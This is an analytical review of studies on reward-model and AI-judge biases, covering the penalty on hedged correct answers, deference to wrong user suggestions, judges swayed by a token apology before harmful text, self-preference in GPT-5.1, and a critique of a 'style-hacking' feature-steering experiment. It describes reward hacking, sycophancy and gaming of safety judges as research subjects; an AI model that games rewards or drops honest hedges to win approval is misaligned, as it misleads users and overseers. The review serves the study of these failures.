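All five reward models favoured wrong answers stated directly over the same wrong answers with a hedge. Hedging the correct answer also lowered their accuracy in choosing it over a direct wrong answer, by an average of 22.6%. When forced to choose, some of the best reward models available therefore sometimes preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged correct one. This matters for honesty because a model trained on such rewards would be rewarded for dropping its hedges when it is wrong. However, the hedge was a fixed phrase in front of short factual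 and mathematical answers, so the result may not carry over to a careful explanation of what is uncertain and why.

In another test, the researchers attached a confidence label (low, medium or high) to each answer and checked whether the label a reward model favoured correlated with whether the answer was correct. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model and practically zero for the worst.

They also re-tested deference to the user, on questions that each reward model had answered correctly when the user made no suggestion.

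| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen base, 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, Llama base, 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen base, 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Allen Institute, Llama base, 8B | 58% | over 99% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

DeBERTa went along with the user about equally often whether the user was right or wrong. The other models went along more often when the user was right, but they still abandoned many correct answers. The two 8-billion-parameter models built on Llama differ by 27 points on wrong suggestions, so training evidently matters a great deal.

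### How much reward goes with a model's own style

Reward models might also favour the writing of particular chatbots, since chatbots wrote much of their training data. Fein and colleagues measured this by asking how typical an answer is of one language model compared with others. For a language model m, the measure is

Δs(m) = log probability per byte under m − median log probability per byte under the other models

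A high value means that m would be unusually likely to write the answer. The researchers calculated this value for ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on 4,800 answers from 24 different models, and correlated it with the rewards.

The average correlation, ignoring sign, was between 0.08 and 0.12 for the five reward models. Squaring these values shows that a model's style is associated with only about 1% of the variation in reward rankings. For individual language models, the correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16% of the variation, which could matter to a developer who pairs one of those models with one of those reward models.

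Even the 16% is only an association, because answers typical of a good model may be better answers, and the measure can't separate the model's phrasing from its quality. The 1% also doesn't measure the effect of style as a whole. The formula subtracts the median of the other models, so habits that all chatbots share, such as frequent use of bullet points, largely cancel out.

### Which biases are easy to remove

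Fein and colleagues also tried removing biases from a finished reward model without retraining it. They averaged its internal states over padded answers and over concise ones, took the difference as a direction p with length 1, and subtracted whatever part of each state h lay along it:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

This worked well for DeBERTa, whose correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The same method reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models. Removing several biases together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

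It failed for deference to the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other losses. The researchers conclude that length and hedging are simple features inside a reward model, while deference is hard to separate from information the model needs. If they are right, more superficial biases should be easier to fix, and layout should be among the easy ones.

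### The case that AI judges put style first

AI judges label training pairs and grade finished chatbots in place of people. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied the grading. They claim that the judges' preferences do not correlate with measured safety, knowledge or instruction following, and that the judges prioritise style over factuality and safety.

Their main test was Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions. An AI judge compares a chatbot's answer to each question with an older GPT-4 model's answer, once in each order, and the chatbot's score is its win rate. For a firmer comparison, the researchers assembled SOS-Bench from 19 existing benchmarks whose questions have known answers. It contains 152,380 questions in three groups, which they treat as measures of honesty (world knowledge), helpfulness (instruction following) and harmlessness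 (safety).

The test sizes that Feuer and colleagues list add up to about 129,000 questions in the safety group, 22,550 in the knowledge group and only 740 in the instruction-following group. A single benchmark on social stereotypes supplies 45% of the safety questions. Another safety benchmark counts wrong answers about dangerous subjects as safe, so a model can score better by knowing less about them. The knowledge group includes coding, maths and reasoning, which correspond only loosely to honesty, as the researchers partly concede.

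Some of the evidence comes from the judge's own sub-scores. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions so that it rated each pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before its overall verdict. They then correlated each sub-score with the overall score across chatbots, using four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic. Separately, they ran a factor analysis on 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o. Factor analysis identifies a few hidden quantities that make the sub-scores rise and fall together. The right-hand column shows how strongly each criterion is linked to the largest of these.

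| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score | Link to the largest shared factor |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 | 0.81 |
| Completeness | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Correctness | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Safety | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Conciseness | 0.11 | −0.10 |

The researchers also edited the answers of their highest-scoring chatbot. Its score fell by 8% when they reduced the variety of its vocabulary, 13% when they changed one important fact per answer, 63% when they made the answers as concise as possible, and 96% when they made them sarcastic. They conclude that judges penalize major errors lightly and unconventional style heavily.

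### Testing that case

The 0.999 correlation between style and the overall score doesn't show how much weight the judge gave to style. If a judge gave most weight to correctness but all the chatbots were equally correct, the overall score would still follow style perfectly. Here correctness also correlates highly with the overall score, and the factor analysis links correctness and style about equally to the same factor, so the data can't show which of them determined the verdicts.

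The definition of style is an even bigger problem. The judge's instructions describe good style as varied and creative, with a conversational and friendly tone and no long or unnecessary lists, generic introductions or pat summaries. Answers in the usual chatbot manner should therefore score low on style. Yet the published example from the winning chatbot opens by calling the user's idea fantastic, continues through seven headed sections of mostly numbered and bulleted lists, and ends by wishing the user luck. The judge most likely gave high style scores to answers it already favoured. If so, the 0.999 is very weak evidence about style and no evidence about lists.

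Safety sub-scores hardly differed between chatbots. Arena-Hard's questions are mainly about programming, data science, business and similar topics, and they rarely involve potential harm. These results therefore can't support the claim that judges put style above safety.

The edits are closer to a fair test because the rest of the set-up stayed the same, but they differ in strength. The factual error in the published example reverses one piece of advice in an answer with dozens of statements, while the sarcastic version of that answer mocks the user throughout. Most people would probably reject the sarcastic version too, though Feuer and colleagues did not ask any. The prompt for concise answers told GPT-4o-mini to delete helpful tips and comments in code, so those answers also lost content. The remaining finding is that one planted error per answer lowered scores only a little when GPT-4o-mini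 was the judge. This is believable, given how many errors the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed.

In another experiment by the same team, adding references to a chatbot's answers cut its score by almost half, and the judge often criticized the references as unnecessary. This result counts against the idea that judges reward anything that looks authoritative.

To support the claim that judges don't track measured quality, Feuer and colleagues compared rankings of eight leading chatbots. LiveBench and HELM, two collections of questions with known answers, correlate at 0.94 with each other but only at 0.51 and 0.40, respectively, with Arena-Hard. With eight chatbots, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.9, which is too wide to show whether the rankings agree. The correlations could also be weak for reasons other than poor judging. A test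 of maths and reasoning needn't rank chatbots in the same order as a test of open-ended help, and comparing only the leading chatbots leaves less variation to correlate.

One study avoids some of these problems by comparing chatbots before and after preference training. The researchers took three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each fine-tuned on a different set of example answers, and examined how DPO training on UltraFeedback pairs changed them.

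| Fine-tuning data | Arena-Hard score | Change in knowledge | Change in instruction following | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 to 12.4 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | 18.0 to 40.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 to 13.8 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

The judge's scores rose far more than any others, which is good evidence that a large gain on Arena-Hard needn't mean a much better model. Knowledge scores fell while the judge's scores rose, so the complaint holds for knowledge. Safety scores, however, rose in all three rows, and rose most in the row where the judge's score did. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error. Another table in the paper lists a safety score of 46.8 instead of 48.5 for what appears to be the same UltraChat model, which would turn its small gain into a small loss.

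The evidence supports a narrower claim than the title suggests, which is that some judges from 2023 and 2024 gave high scores to answers whose measured accuracy was slightly worse. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) notes that the documentation for Arena-Hard's second version recommends Gemini 2.5 as the judge, with a statistical adjustment for style.

### When the judge is asked about safety

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested AI judges on questions about harm. Specialists wrote 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexual content and child sexual abuse material. The researchers collected 2,303 pairs of answers to them and asked 11 judges, mostly models released in 2024, which answer in each pair was safer.

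They then altered the answers without making them any safer. One alteration added a sentence of apology and refusal to the start of an otherwise unchanged answer. In their example, the chatbot apologises, says it can't respond, then writes the requested posts claiming that chemtrails are real. Other alterations added a fake source, a closing offer of further help, or extra words that didn't change the meaning.

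The researchers tested the judges on each alteration in two ways. In the first test, the judges compared an answer with an altered copy of itself, so the correct verdict was a tie. In the second, the judges compared answers from two chatbots, and the researchers recorded how much one chatbot's win rate changed when all its answers were altered.

| Judge | Net preference for the apology between near-identical answers | Shift in win rate between chatbots |
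|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97% | 15 points |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 13 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67% | 10 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 66% | 6 points |
| Mistral Large | 39% | 1 point |
| Command R Plus | −2% | 1 point |
| Command R | −49% | −8 points |

For the apology, the smaller numbers are more informative than the 98% emphasized in the abstract (97% in the results table). When two answers are nearly identical, nothing else distinguishes them, so even a slight preference decides the verdict. When the answers really differed, the same apology moved win rates by at most 15 points. That is still a large effect for a sentence that doesn't make the answer any less harmful, and it exceeds many of the differences developers report between chatbots.

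Extra words changed win rates by at most 2.5 points, slightly lowering them for most judges. Fake sources lowered them by up to 8 points, much as added references did on Arena-Hard. These judges favored only the surface feature that usually comes with a safe answer, the apology. An apology generally means a refusal, and most of the judges appear to have used it as a proxy for safety, just as a reward model that can't check facts may use a list as a proxy for accuracy.

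The judges' agreement with human raters ranged from 62% to 71%, and those that agreed most weren't consistently harder to fool. A majority vote of three judges with opposite biases did better than most single judges, though apologies and the order of the answers still swayed it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking narrower questions, such as whether an answer contains misinformation. This seems sensible, but they did not test it.

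### Judges from late 2025

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) studied more recent judges in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*. They had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose between the answers in 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM, and compared the models' choices with those of the original annotators. They looked for traits associated with the models' choices using the method that Movva and colleagues had applied to human choices. This isn't a controlled test, since the two answers in a pair can differ in many ways.

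The AI judges were stricter than the human annotators on harmful requests. When an answer fulfilled an inappropriate or harmful request instead of refusing it, the effect on its win rate was about six points less favourable with GPT-5.1 and Claude than with the annotators. A reward model trained on LMArena votes did badly on safety questions, so replacing those voters with AI judges would probably make the reward safer, at some risk of encouraging too many refusals.

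The judges also favoured concrete structures and measurable processes, while people leaned towards flexibility and uncertainty. This seems to be a preference for a certain kind of advice as much as for a style. The difference in style was clearer in a separate set of Reddit comments on academic life, where GPT-5.1 favoured longer, more formal comments and people favoured shorter, more casual ones. GPT-5.1 agreed with the human choice about 70% of the time on the main dataset but only about 30% of the time on the Reddit data as a whole, where chance would give 50%. A judge that is reasonable for chatbot answers can evidently still be quite wrong about what a particular community values.

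GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI's own models 12 percentage points more often than people did. Familiar phrasing could explain this, but so could refusals, because the feature about harmful requests was active in about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 picked the OpenAI answer and people didn't.

These findings don't show whether the judges put style above accuracy, because Wedgwood and colleagues, like Movva and colleagues before them, removed every prompt with an objectively correct answer. The 32 features they extracted, only 18 of which received a reliable label, also capture only part of what drives the verdicts. Together, the features predict a judge's choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66, while a network trained on the full text embeddings reaches 0.81 to 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5, so the features account for between a third and a half of the network's improvement over guessing.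 The rest could reflect style, substance or both.

### From a biased score to a changed chatbot

None of these tests involved training a chatbot on the biased scores and checking what it learned. Fein and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the starting model, the training algorithm and the sampling method may all affect whether a bias spreads to the chatbot.

The test answers were often artificial, and a reward can only strengthen what a chatbot already writes sometimes. Few chatbots apologise, refuse and then write the harmful text anyway, so at first there would be little of that behaviour to reward. Direct wrong answers are common in any chatbot's output, so the penalty for hedging is a more realistic danger.

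Fein and colleagues came closest to real training when they had reward models pick the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. The average absolute correlation between reward and length within a prompt was only 0.10, and removing the length direction reduced it to 0.04. On maths problems, the same correction raised the accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1% to 62.8%, so the length bias that was clear in the controlled pairs had lowered accuracy by less than one point. But picking from 64 answers is mild optimisation, and under the exponential formula for KL-penalised training, a preference this slight can grow much larger when β is small.

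## The experiment that traced preference training to style features

Ferrao and colleagues wanted to find out what a language model learns from preference pairs. Ordinary training changes billions of weights at once, and nobody can tell from the changes what the model has learned. So the researchers froze the model and let training influence it only by raising or lowering the features of a sparse autoencoder. Most of these features have readable labels, which should show which concepts the training relied on.

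They call the method feature steering with reinforcement learning (FSRL), although it trains on fixed preference pairs and involves no reinforcement learning in the usual sense. The results changed a great deal between the first version of their paper, posted in September 2025, and the third, posted in December. The third version reports by far the largest shifts towards style and adds a 9-billion-parameter model (9B) to the original 2-billion-parameter one (2B).

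### A frozen model with one adjustable layer

Both models belong to Google's Gemma 2 family, and Google had already trained them to follow instructions. The autoencoders come from Gemma Scope, a public collection built for these models. Ferrao and colleagues attached their adapter at layer 12. On the 2B model they also tried layers 6, 18 and 24, but layer 12 gave the lowest loss. They had expected a middle layer to work best, because early layers mostly handle low-level details of the text and the last layers specialise in predicting the next token.

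At each token, the model computes its internal state x at layer 12 as usual. The adapter, a single layer of trainable weights, reads x and produces a list v with one adjustment per feature. The autoencoder's decoder turns these adjustments into a correction to the state, and the rest of the model continues from the corrected state:

v = sign(z) × ReLU(|z| − θ), where z = W_a x + b_a

x_steered = x + W_dec v

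Here z holds the raw adjustments, and θ holds a threshold for each feature, which training also sets. If a feature's threshold is 0.2, a raw adjustment of 0.5 raises the feature by 0.3, one of −0.5 lowers it by 0.3, and one of 0.1 has no effect. The thresholds let the adapter leave most features unchanged most of the time.

Only the correction passes through the decoder. The original state stays in the sum, so the model keeps any information the autoencoder would have lost. The adapter can also raise a feature that the text doesn't activate.

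An adapter at one layer might seem too limited to stand in for real preference training. Ferrao and colleagues answer this by comparing it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning method that adds a simple correction to a model's weight matrices. Suppose the next operation multiplies the state by a matrix W. As long as the same features stay above their thresholds, the correction is a linear function of x plus a constant. Correcting the state then has the same effect, apart from the constant, as leaving it alone and changing W to W + WA, with

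A = W_dec M W_a

where M keeps the steered features and sets the rest to zero. The rank of A, which limits how complicated the change can be, is at most the number of steered features.

Other researchers have proved that LoRA can reproduce any target model with the same architecture if the rank is high enough, and Ferrao and colleagues claim this guarantee for their adapter too. They concede that in the worst case the proof requires changes at every layer. They also note that their adapter can't distinguish between earlier computations that produce the same state.

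### The loss and the data

The adapter learns from the SimPO loss, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in *SimPO* (2024). An answer's reward is its average log probability per token, multiplied by a constant β:

r(answer) = (β / number of tokens) × log P(answer | prompt)

For one preference pair, the loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − γ) + α × Σ|v|

Ferrao and colleagues added the last term, which penalizes the total size of the adapter's adjustments to push training toward using few of them.

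The loss divides by the number of tokens because every extra token lowers an answer's total log probability. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, says this step guards against length bias, and *SimPO* reports strong results without exploiting that bias. The loss therefore limits the influence of length, one aspect of style, before the experiment begins.

SimPO's reward also matches the likelihoods the model uses when it writes. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes that with DPO, the answer with the higher reward is often not the one the model is more likely to write. But because SimPO drops the reference model, nothing in its loss keeps the trained model close to where it started. Ferrao and colleagues say that SimPO generally needs a low learning rate to keep the text coherent.

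The margin γ keeps the loss high until the model scores the preferred answer clearly above the rejected one. For the 2B model, the researchers set β to 10 and γ to 5, so a model that gave both answers the same average log probability would have a loss of 5.01. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly, or separates only slightly, affect training the most. Once the gap is well beyond the margin, a pair has almost no further influence.

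The untouched 2B model had a loss of 6.99, which is worse than if it had favored neither answer, so it probably gave many of the rejected answers the higher average probability. In the third version, steering lowered the loss to 2.58, the same loss that a gap of about 2.5 on every pair would give.

The pairs come from a version of UltraFeedback in which a Llama 3 model wrote the answers and the reward model ArmoRM, rather than GPT-4, ranked them. The adapter therefore learned ArmoRM's preferences, which may include a bias toward structure like the one Bharadwaj and colleagues measured in other reward models.

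In the second version, Ferrao and colleagues also gave the 2B model ordinary preference training, updating all its weights on the same loss. Full training lowered the loss from 6.99 to 2.19, and the adapter lowered it to 2.60, which is about 91% of the reduction. The adapter steered roughly 360 features per token, a small fraction of the 65,536 in the dictionary but far more than the 21 or so that are active in the autoencoder alone at a typical token.

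### How features became "alignment" or "style"

There were too many features to sort by hand, so Ferrao and colleagues used DeepSeek V3, a language model. They gave it the machine-written feature labels from Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing autoencoder features, but not the text on which each feature is active. For each label, they asked DeepSeek separately whether the feature was related to alignment and whether it was related to formatting. The whole process cost about $20.

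The alignment group is much broader than honesty and safety. The instructions list morality, deception, flattery, power-seeking, self-awareness, harmful content, social bias, refusals, evasiveness, and complex planning towards a goal, even when it is harmless. They exclude factual knowledge.

The style group covers punctuation, capital letters, spacing, code formatting, lists, headings, length, repetition and markers of formal or informal tone. It includes features that readers would recognise as chatbot style, but also every feature for a comma or a line break.

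In the 2B model's dictionary, 11,143 features (17%) were labelled as alignment and 15,391 (23%) as style, with a few hundred in both groups. About 60% were in neither, and these presumably respond mostly to topics, facts and vocabulary. One researcher also labelled a sample by hand, and those labels matched DeepSeek's well for style but only moderately for alignment.

### The shift in active features

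After grouping the features, Ferrao and colleagues measured each group's share of the active features at each token, first in the unmodified model and then with the adapter on. They used shares because the adapter activates so many more features that the raw count of almost any group would rise.

| Group | Change in share, 2B | Change in share, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | −43.5% | −54.2% |
| Style | +154.8% | +256.5% |

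The changes are relative to each group's starting share. If style features had made up 20% of the active features, a 154.8% rise would take them to 51%, and a 43.5% fall would take an alignment group of the same size to about 11%. The mix of active features shifted heavily towards style in both models, and more so in the larger one.

A falling share of alignment features doesn't mean that the adapter suppressed them, as Ferrao and colleagues warned in the first version of their paper. Suppose 20 features are active at a token and four of them (20%) concern alignment. If the adapter activates another 40 features, two of which concern alignment, the share drops to 10% even though the number of active alignment features rises to six. The table therefore shows that the adapter used style features out of proportion to their normal presence, but it doesn't show whether the adapter reduced the activity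 of features for honesty or harm.

### Switching off the steering

Shares also can't show whether steering style features helped reduce the loss. To find out, Ferrao and colleagues set the adapter's adjustments to zero for one group of features at a time and measured the loss again without retraining. Zeroing the adjustments to honesty features, for example, stops the adapter from changing those features but leaves them working in the model.

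| Steering | Loss, 2B | Loss, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Without alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Without style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |

In the 2B model, steering alignment features contributed almost nothing to the result. Switching it off raised the loss by 0.05, compared with a total improvement of 4.41 over the untouched model. Switching off the steering of style features raised the loss by 2.54, undoing more than half of that improvement. The resulting loss of 5.12 was again slightly worse than that of a model that gives both answers the same average probability.

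The 9B model depended less on style. Removing style steering raised its loss by 0.75, about 3.6 times the 0.21 increase from removing alignment steering.

Because the groups differ in size, Ferrao and colleagues divide each increase by the number of features in the group:

loss per feature = (loss without the group − loss with all steering) / number of features in the group

If every feature mattered equally, this figure would be the same for both groups. In the 2B model, it is about 37 times as high for style (2.54/15,391 against 0.05/11,143). In the 9B model, the ratio is about 5.5 based on the ablation figures, but it is listed as nearly 6 in the main text and 4.83 in an appendix. Adjusting for sorting errors lowers the ratios to 21.7 for the 2B model and 3.1 for the 9B model.

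The 37 is less precise than it looks. Its denominator depends on the difference between 2.58 and 2.63, so rounding alone could put the true ratio anywhere from about 31 to 46. "Loss per feature" is also an average over a few heavily used features and thousands that hardly matter. In the second version, Ferrao and colleagues found that the adapter steered a small subset of features orders of magnitude more often than the rest, in both groups.

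The two groups also don't act independently. The second version includes a test with both switched off, in which the loss rose by 3.00, more than the total of 1.89 from switching off alignment (0.28) and style (1.61) separately. Evidently, either each group's adjustments partly compensate when the other is gone, or the two sets only work properly together. Ferrao and colleagues take this as a sign that style and alignment are entangled inside the model. It also means that no single number can describe how much either group contributes.

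### Retraining without style features

The adapter had learned its adjustments as a set, so ablating some of them left the rest poorly matched to the new situation, a drawback of any ablation test. Ferrao and colleagues therefore trained new adapters that could not adjust style features at any point, which gave these adapters a chance to find another way of satisfying the preferences.

| | 2B, all features | 2B, style masked | 9B, all features | 9B, style masked |
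|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference loss | 2.58 | 3.90 | 2.46 | 2.62 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.10 | 60.13 | 62.08 | 62.80 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 7.05 | 1.97 | 0.00 | 18.57 |

The preference loss rose in both models, as expected if style features are useful for the task, but it rose much less than in the ablation. Without adjusting any features from the style group, the retrained 2B adapter still achieved 70% of the original improvement, and the 9B adapter's loss ended only 0.16 above that of the unrestricted adapter. The unrestricted adapters lowered the loss mainly through style features, but those features were hardly necessary, at least in the 9B model.

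The TruthfulQA result bears most directly on honesty. The benchmark consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the form used here measures how much probability a model gives to the true answers in a fixed list. When the adapter had to leave style alone, the 2B model gained four points and the 9B model gained 0.7. The paper's second version reports an uncertainty of about 1.6 points for each of the 2B model's scores, so the four-point gain is suggestive, but the 0.7-point gain could easily be chance.

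The 2B model scored almost the same with all features available (56.10) as it did untouched (55.77), so the result doesn't show that steering style made it less truthful. Full training on the same preferences, with no restriction on style, raised the score to 61.35. The masking experiment suggests that the adapter missed out on a gain in truthfulness when it could use style features, and recovered most of that gain when it couldn't.

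Ferrao and colleagues explain the difference between the two models by how much each normally relies on the features in the style group. They added up the activity of those features in the models without the adapter, as a share of the activity of all features:

style share of activity = Σ|f| over style features / Σ|f| over all features

On three benchmarks, the style group accounted for 46% to 53% of activity in the 2B model but only 16% to 21% in the 9B model. The researchers infer that in the smaller model these features are the main means of control and are mixed up with everything else, including truthfulness. Masking them forced the adapter to use features where truthfulness was less entangled with style. In the larger model, style and truthfulness were already fairly separate, so there was less to gain from masking.

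Ferrao and colleagues explain the maths scores in the same way. In the 2B model, they suggest, the adapter had to use less suitable features, and the resulting errors built up over a long solution. In the 9B model, style steering had been suppressing the reasoning, and removing it restored some of the ability. This explanation is coherent, but they devised it to fit results they already had, and they offer no clear account of the mixed results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They also tested only two models, so any other difference between the models could explain why their maths scores changed differently.

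### What changed between versions

The first version used a simpler adapter that could raise features but not lower them. The second version introduced the adapter with thresholds and kept the old one for comparison. The ablation figures below for the old adapter come from the second version.

| | First adapter, 2B | Second version, 2B | Third version, 2B | Third version, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
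| Change in style share | +2% to +4% | −2% to −3% | +154.8% | +256.5% |
| Change in alignment share | −5% to −11% | −4% to −5% | −43.5% | −54.2% |
| Loss with all steering | 2.71 | 2.60 | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Loss without alignment steering | 3.17 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Loss without style steering | 3.50 | 4.21 | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Style's effect per feature, relative to alignment's | 1.2 | 4.2 | about 37 | about 5.5 |

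In every column, switching off style steering raises the loss more than switching off steering for the other group of features. Almost all the other figures vary. The style share rises slightly, then falls slightly, then more than doubles. In the second version, the shares of both groups fell, so Ferrao and colleagues relied there on the ablation rather than the shares. The ratio for the 2B model grows about thirtyfold from the first adapter to the third version, while the loss with all steering hardly changes.

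The labels may be part of the reason. In the third version, Ferrao and colleagues say that Neuronpedia had no labels for the autoencoder they had used with the earlier adapters, yet the second version reports labels for 99.8% of its features. Those labels probably came from a different autoencoder of the same size, so each feature would have had the description of an unrelated one. This would explain some puzzling results in the second version, where the most heavily used features had labels about Japanese words, chemical compounds, and healthcare and employment. It would also explain why neither group's share changed much.

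If so, the earlier versions provide no evidence about style. They would also show that two more or less arbitrary groups of features can produce a ratio of 4.2 in favour of "style", which is close enough to the 9B model's ratio to be a concern.

The adapter's side effects changed too. In the second version, it lowered the 2B model's maths score from 53 to 44, and Ferrao and colleagues presented this as an advantage over full training, which lowered it to 4. In the third version, the adapter lowers it to 7. The large shift towards style appears in this third-version model, which the adapter disrupted far more than the second-version one and whose published answers often run words together.

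### The conclusion Ferrao and colleagues draw

They call what they found "style-hacking", by analogy with reward hacking. In their view, preference optimisation uses an answer's presentation as a proxy for its quality. Training adjusts presentation features because doing so lowers the preference loss more effectively than adjusting features for concepts like honesty.

Together, the results make a stronger case than any one of the tables. Nothing in the set-up directed the adapter towards style. It could adjust tens of thousands of features, including thousands related to ethics, deception and harm, and the penalty on v discouraged adjustments that did little to reduce the preference loss. In both models, the adapter adjusted style features far out of proportion to their normal activity, and the loss rose most when the researchers removed those adjustments. When they prevented the adapter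 from using style features, the preference loss got worse but the truthfulness score rose, as one would expect if the preferences partly conflict with the truth.

The adapter's steering also seems to depend little on what the user asked. In three published examples from the 2B model, about Broadway actors, the names of US states and music from the 1920s, the adapter steers the same five features most strongly. Their labels include legal proceedings, mathematical notation and punctuation around speech. Ferrao and colleagues call this a universal formatting mask that imposes a rigid structure whatever the subject.

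They present the result as a mechanism behind Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. They argue that simple preference signals can reward surface traits over the deeper qualities developers wanted. They also connect the result to the influence of style on chatbot rankings, and recommend their method for auditing what any kind of post-training teaches a model.

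Ferrao and colleagues make a claim about preference optimisation in general, not only about this adapter. To generalise, they rely on the comparison with LoRA and on the idea that an adapter restricted to labelled features faithfully shows the pressures that act on a model in ordinary training. The comparison shows at most that the adapter could represent the same solution as ordinary training. Whether it would reach that solution through the same features is an empirical question, and the gap between the two methods on TruthfulQA (56 against 61 in the second version) is a reason to doubt that it would.

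## Is the feature-level finding an artefact?

One can object to almost every step in Ferrao and colleagues' reasoning from their measurements to the conclusion that preference training rewards style over honesty. Some objections are minor, but a few considerably change how the results should be interpreted, especially for the 9B model.

### What the "alignment" group contains

The alignment group mixes things developers want, such as honesty, with things they are trying to prevent, such as deception and violence. If the whole group becomes less active, the model might be drawing less on honesty or less on violence, and the second would be good news. Even a single feature can be ambiguous, because a feature for deception could be active both when a model lies and when it warns someone about a scam.

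This objection weakens the claim that the adapter suppresses alignment concepts more than the claim that it hardly relies on them, because the ablation undoes decreases in feature activation as well as increases. If the adapter had lowered the loss by turning down features for violence, undoing those adjustments would have raised it. In the 2B model, undoing all the alignment adjustments raised the loss by only 0.05.

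A better test would split the group into categories such as honesty, refusals and harmful content, and ablate each separately. This would take little compute, since it needs no retraining. Until someone does it, there is no feature-level result about honesty in particular, although honesty is the example in the paper's abstract.

### How shares can mislead

The alignment share can fall even if no alignment features are suppressed. Suppose, using numbers close to the real ones for the 2B model, that 100 features are active at a token, of which 23 concern alignment and 19 concern style. If an adapter switches on 60 more style features and changes nothing else, the alignment share drops from 23% to about 14% (23 of 160), and the style share rises from 19% to about 49% (79 of 160). These are relative changes of −38% and +160%. The published changes are −43.5% and +154.8%, so adding style features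 could account for nearly all of both.

The paper doesn't make clear whether the shares cover all features active after steering, as in this example, or only those that the adapter adjusts. The published averages are more consistent with the second reading.

| | Alignment, 2B | Style, 2B | Alignment, 9B | Style, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal share | 22.8% | 19.4% | 19.2% | 11.7% |
| Share with the adapter | 12.9% | 49.5% | 8.8% | 41.7% |

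In the 9B model, about 130 features are normally active at a token, including roughly 25 for alignment and 15 for style. The adapter adjusts 58 features on average. If all 58 adjustments switched on new style features, style would make up 73 of 188 active features, or 39%, and alignment would make up 13%. The reported style share is higher than this, and the reported alignment share is lower. Averaging over tokens could make the calculation slightly inexact, but the reported shares most likely describe only the adapter's adjustments, compared with the autoencoder's normal activity.

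If so, the 54% drop means that the adapter adjusts a different mix of features from the one the model normally uses, with about five alignment features and 24 style features per token. It doesn't measure a fall in any feature's activity. Some of the adjustments may even turn style features down, since reductions count as adjustments too. Ferrao and colleagues describe the pattern as "suppressing abstract alignment concepts in favor of amplifying stylistic ones", but these shares can't establish that.

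An adapter that selected features at random would also seem to avoid alignment features. These make up 17% of the 2B model's dictionary and style features make up 23%, so random selection would produce an apparent 26% fall in alignment and a 21% rise in style. More than half of the reported fall could therefore come from the choice of baseline. The evidence for the style result is much stronger, because the adapter selects style features about twice as often as random selection would.

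The ablations are therefore much better evidence than the shares.

### Sorting errors

One researcher checked DeepSeek's sorting by labelling 300 random features per group for each model, without seeing DeepSeek's answers. Agreement was measured with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Plain accuracy is less informative here because most features belong to neither group. For example, DeepSeek agreed with the researcher on 84.7% of the 2B alignment labels, but answering "no" every time would have scored 83%.

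| Group | MCC | Features in the group that the researcher also put there | Features the researcher put there that DeepSeek found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, 2B | 0.45 | 55% | 53% |
| Style, 2B | 0.76 | 93% | 73% |
| Alignment, 9B | 0.55 | 53% | 71% |
| Style, 9B | 0.46 | 82% | 34% |

The researcher judged that nearly half of the "alignment" features don't belong in the group. Including these irrelevant features lowers the group's loss per feature, which makes alignment look weaker than it is.

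Ferrao and colleagues answer this with what they call a worst-case calculation. They assume that every wrongly included feature contributes nothing, and shrink each group accordingly. This gives the lower ratios of 21.7 for the 2B model and 3.1 for the 9B model. They calculate the 3.1 from their figure of 4.83; starting from 5.5 would give 3.6. They add that if some of the wrongly included features are actually powerful style features, moving them to the style group would widen the gap.

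This is a reasonable reply, but it covers only features that DeepSeek wrongly included. DeepSeek also missed features, including 44 of 67 for style in the 9B model (last column of the table). The true style group in that model may have more than twice the 1,889 features in the paper.

The missing features undermine several of the comparisons between the two models. When the researchers retrained the 9B adapter without style features, it could probably still adjust about two-thirds of them. The loss ended only 0.16 higher, but this is therefore weak evidence that the adapter could do without style. DeepSeek's omissions may also partly explain why style seemed to account for much less of the activity in the 9B model than in the 2B model.

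Sorting errors could therefore hide an effect of style as well as exaggerate one. With both groups switched off, the 9B adapter keeps 1.99 of its 3.63 improvement. More than half of the improvement therefore came through features in neither group, and nobody knows how many of those are style features that DeepSeek missed.

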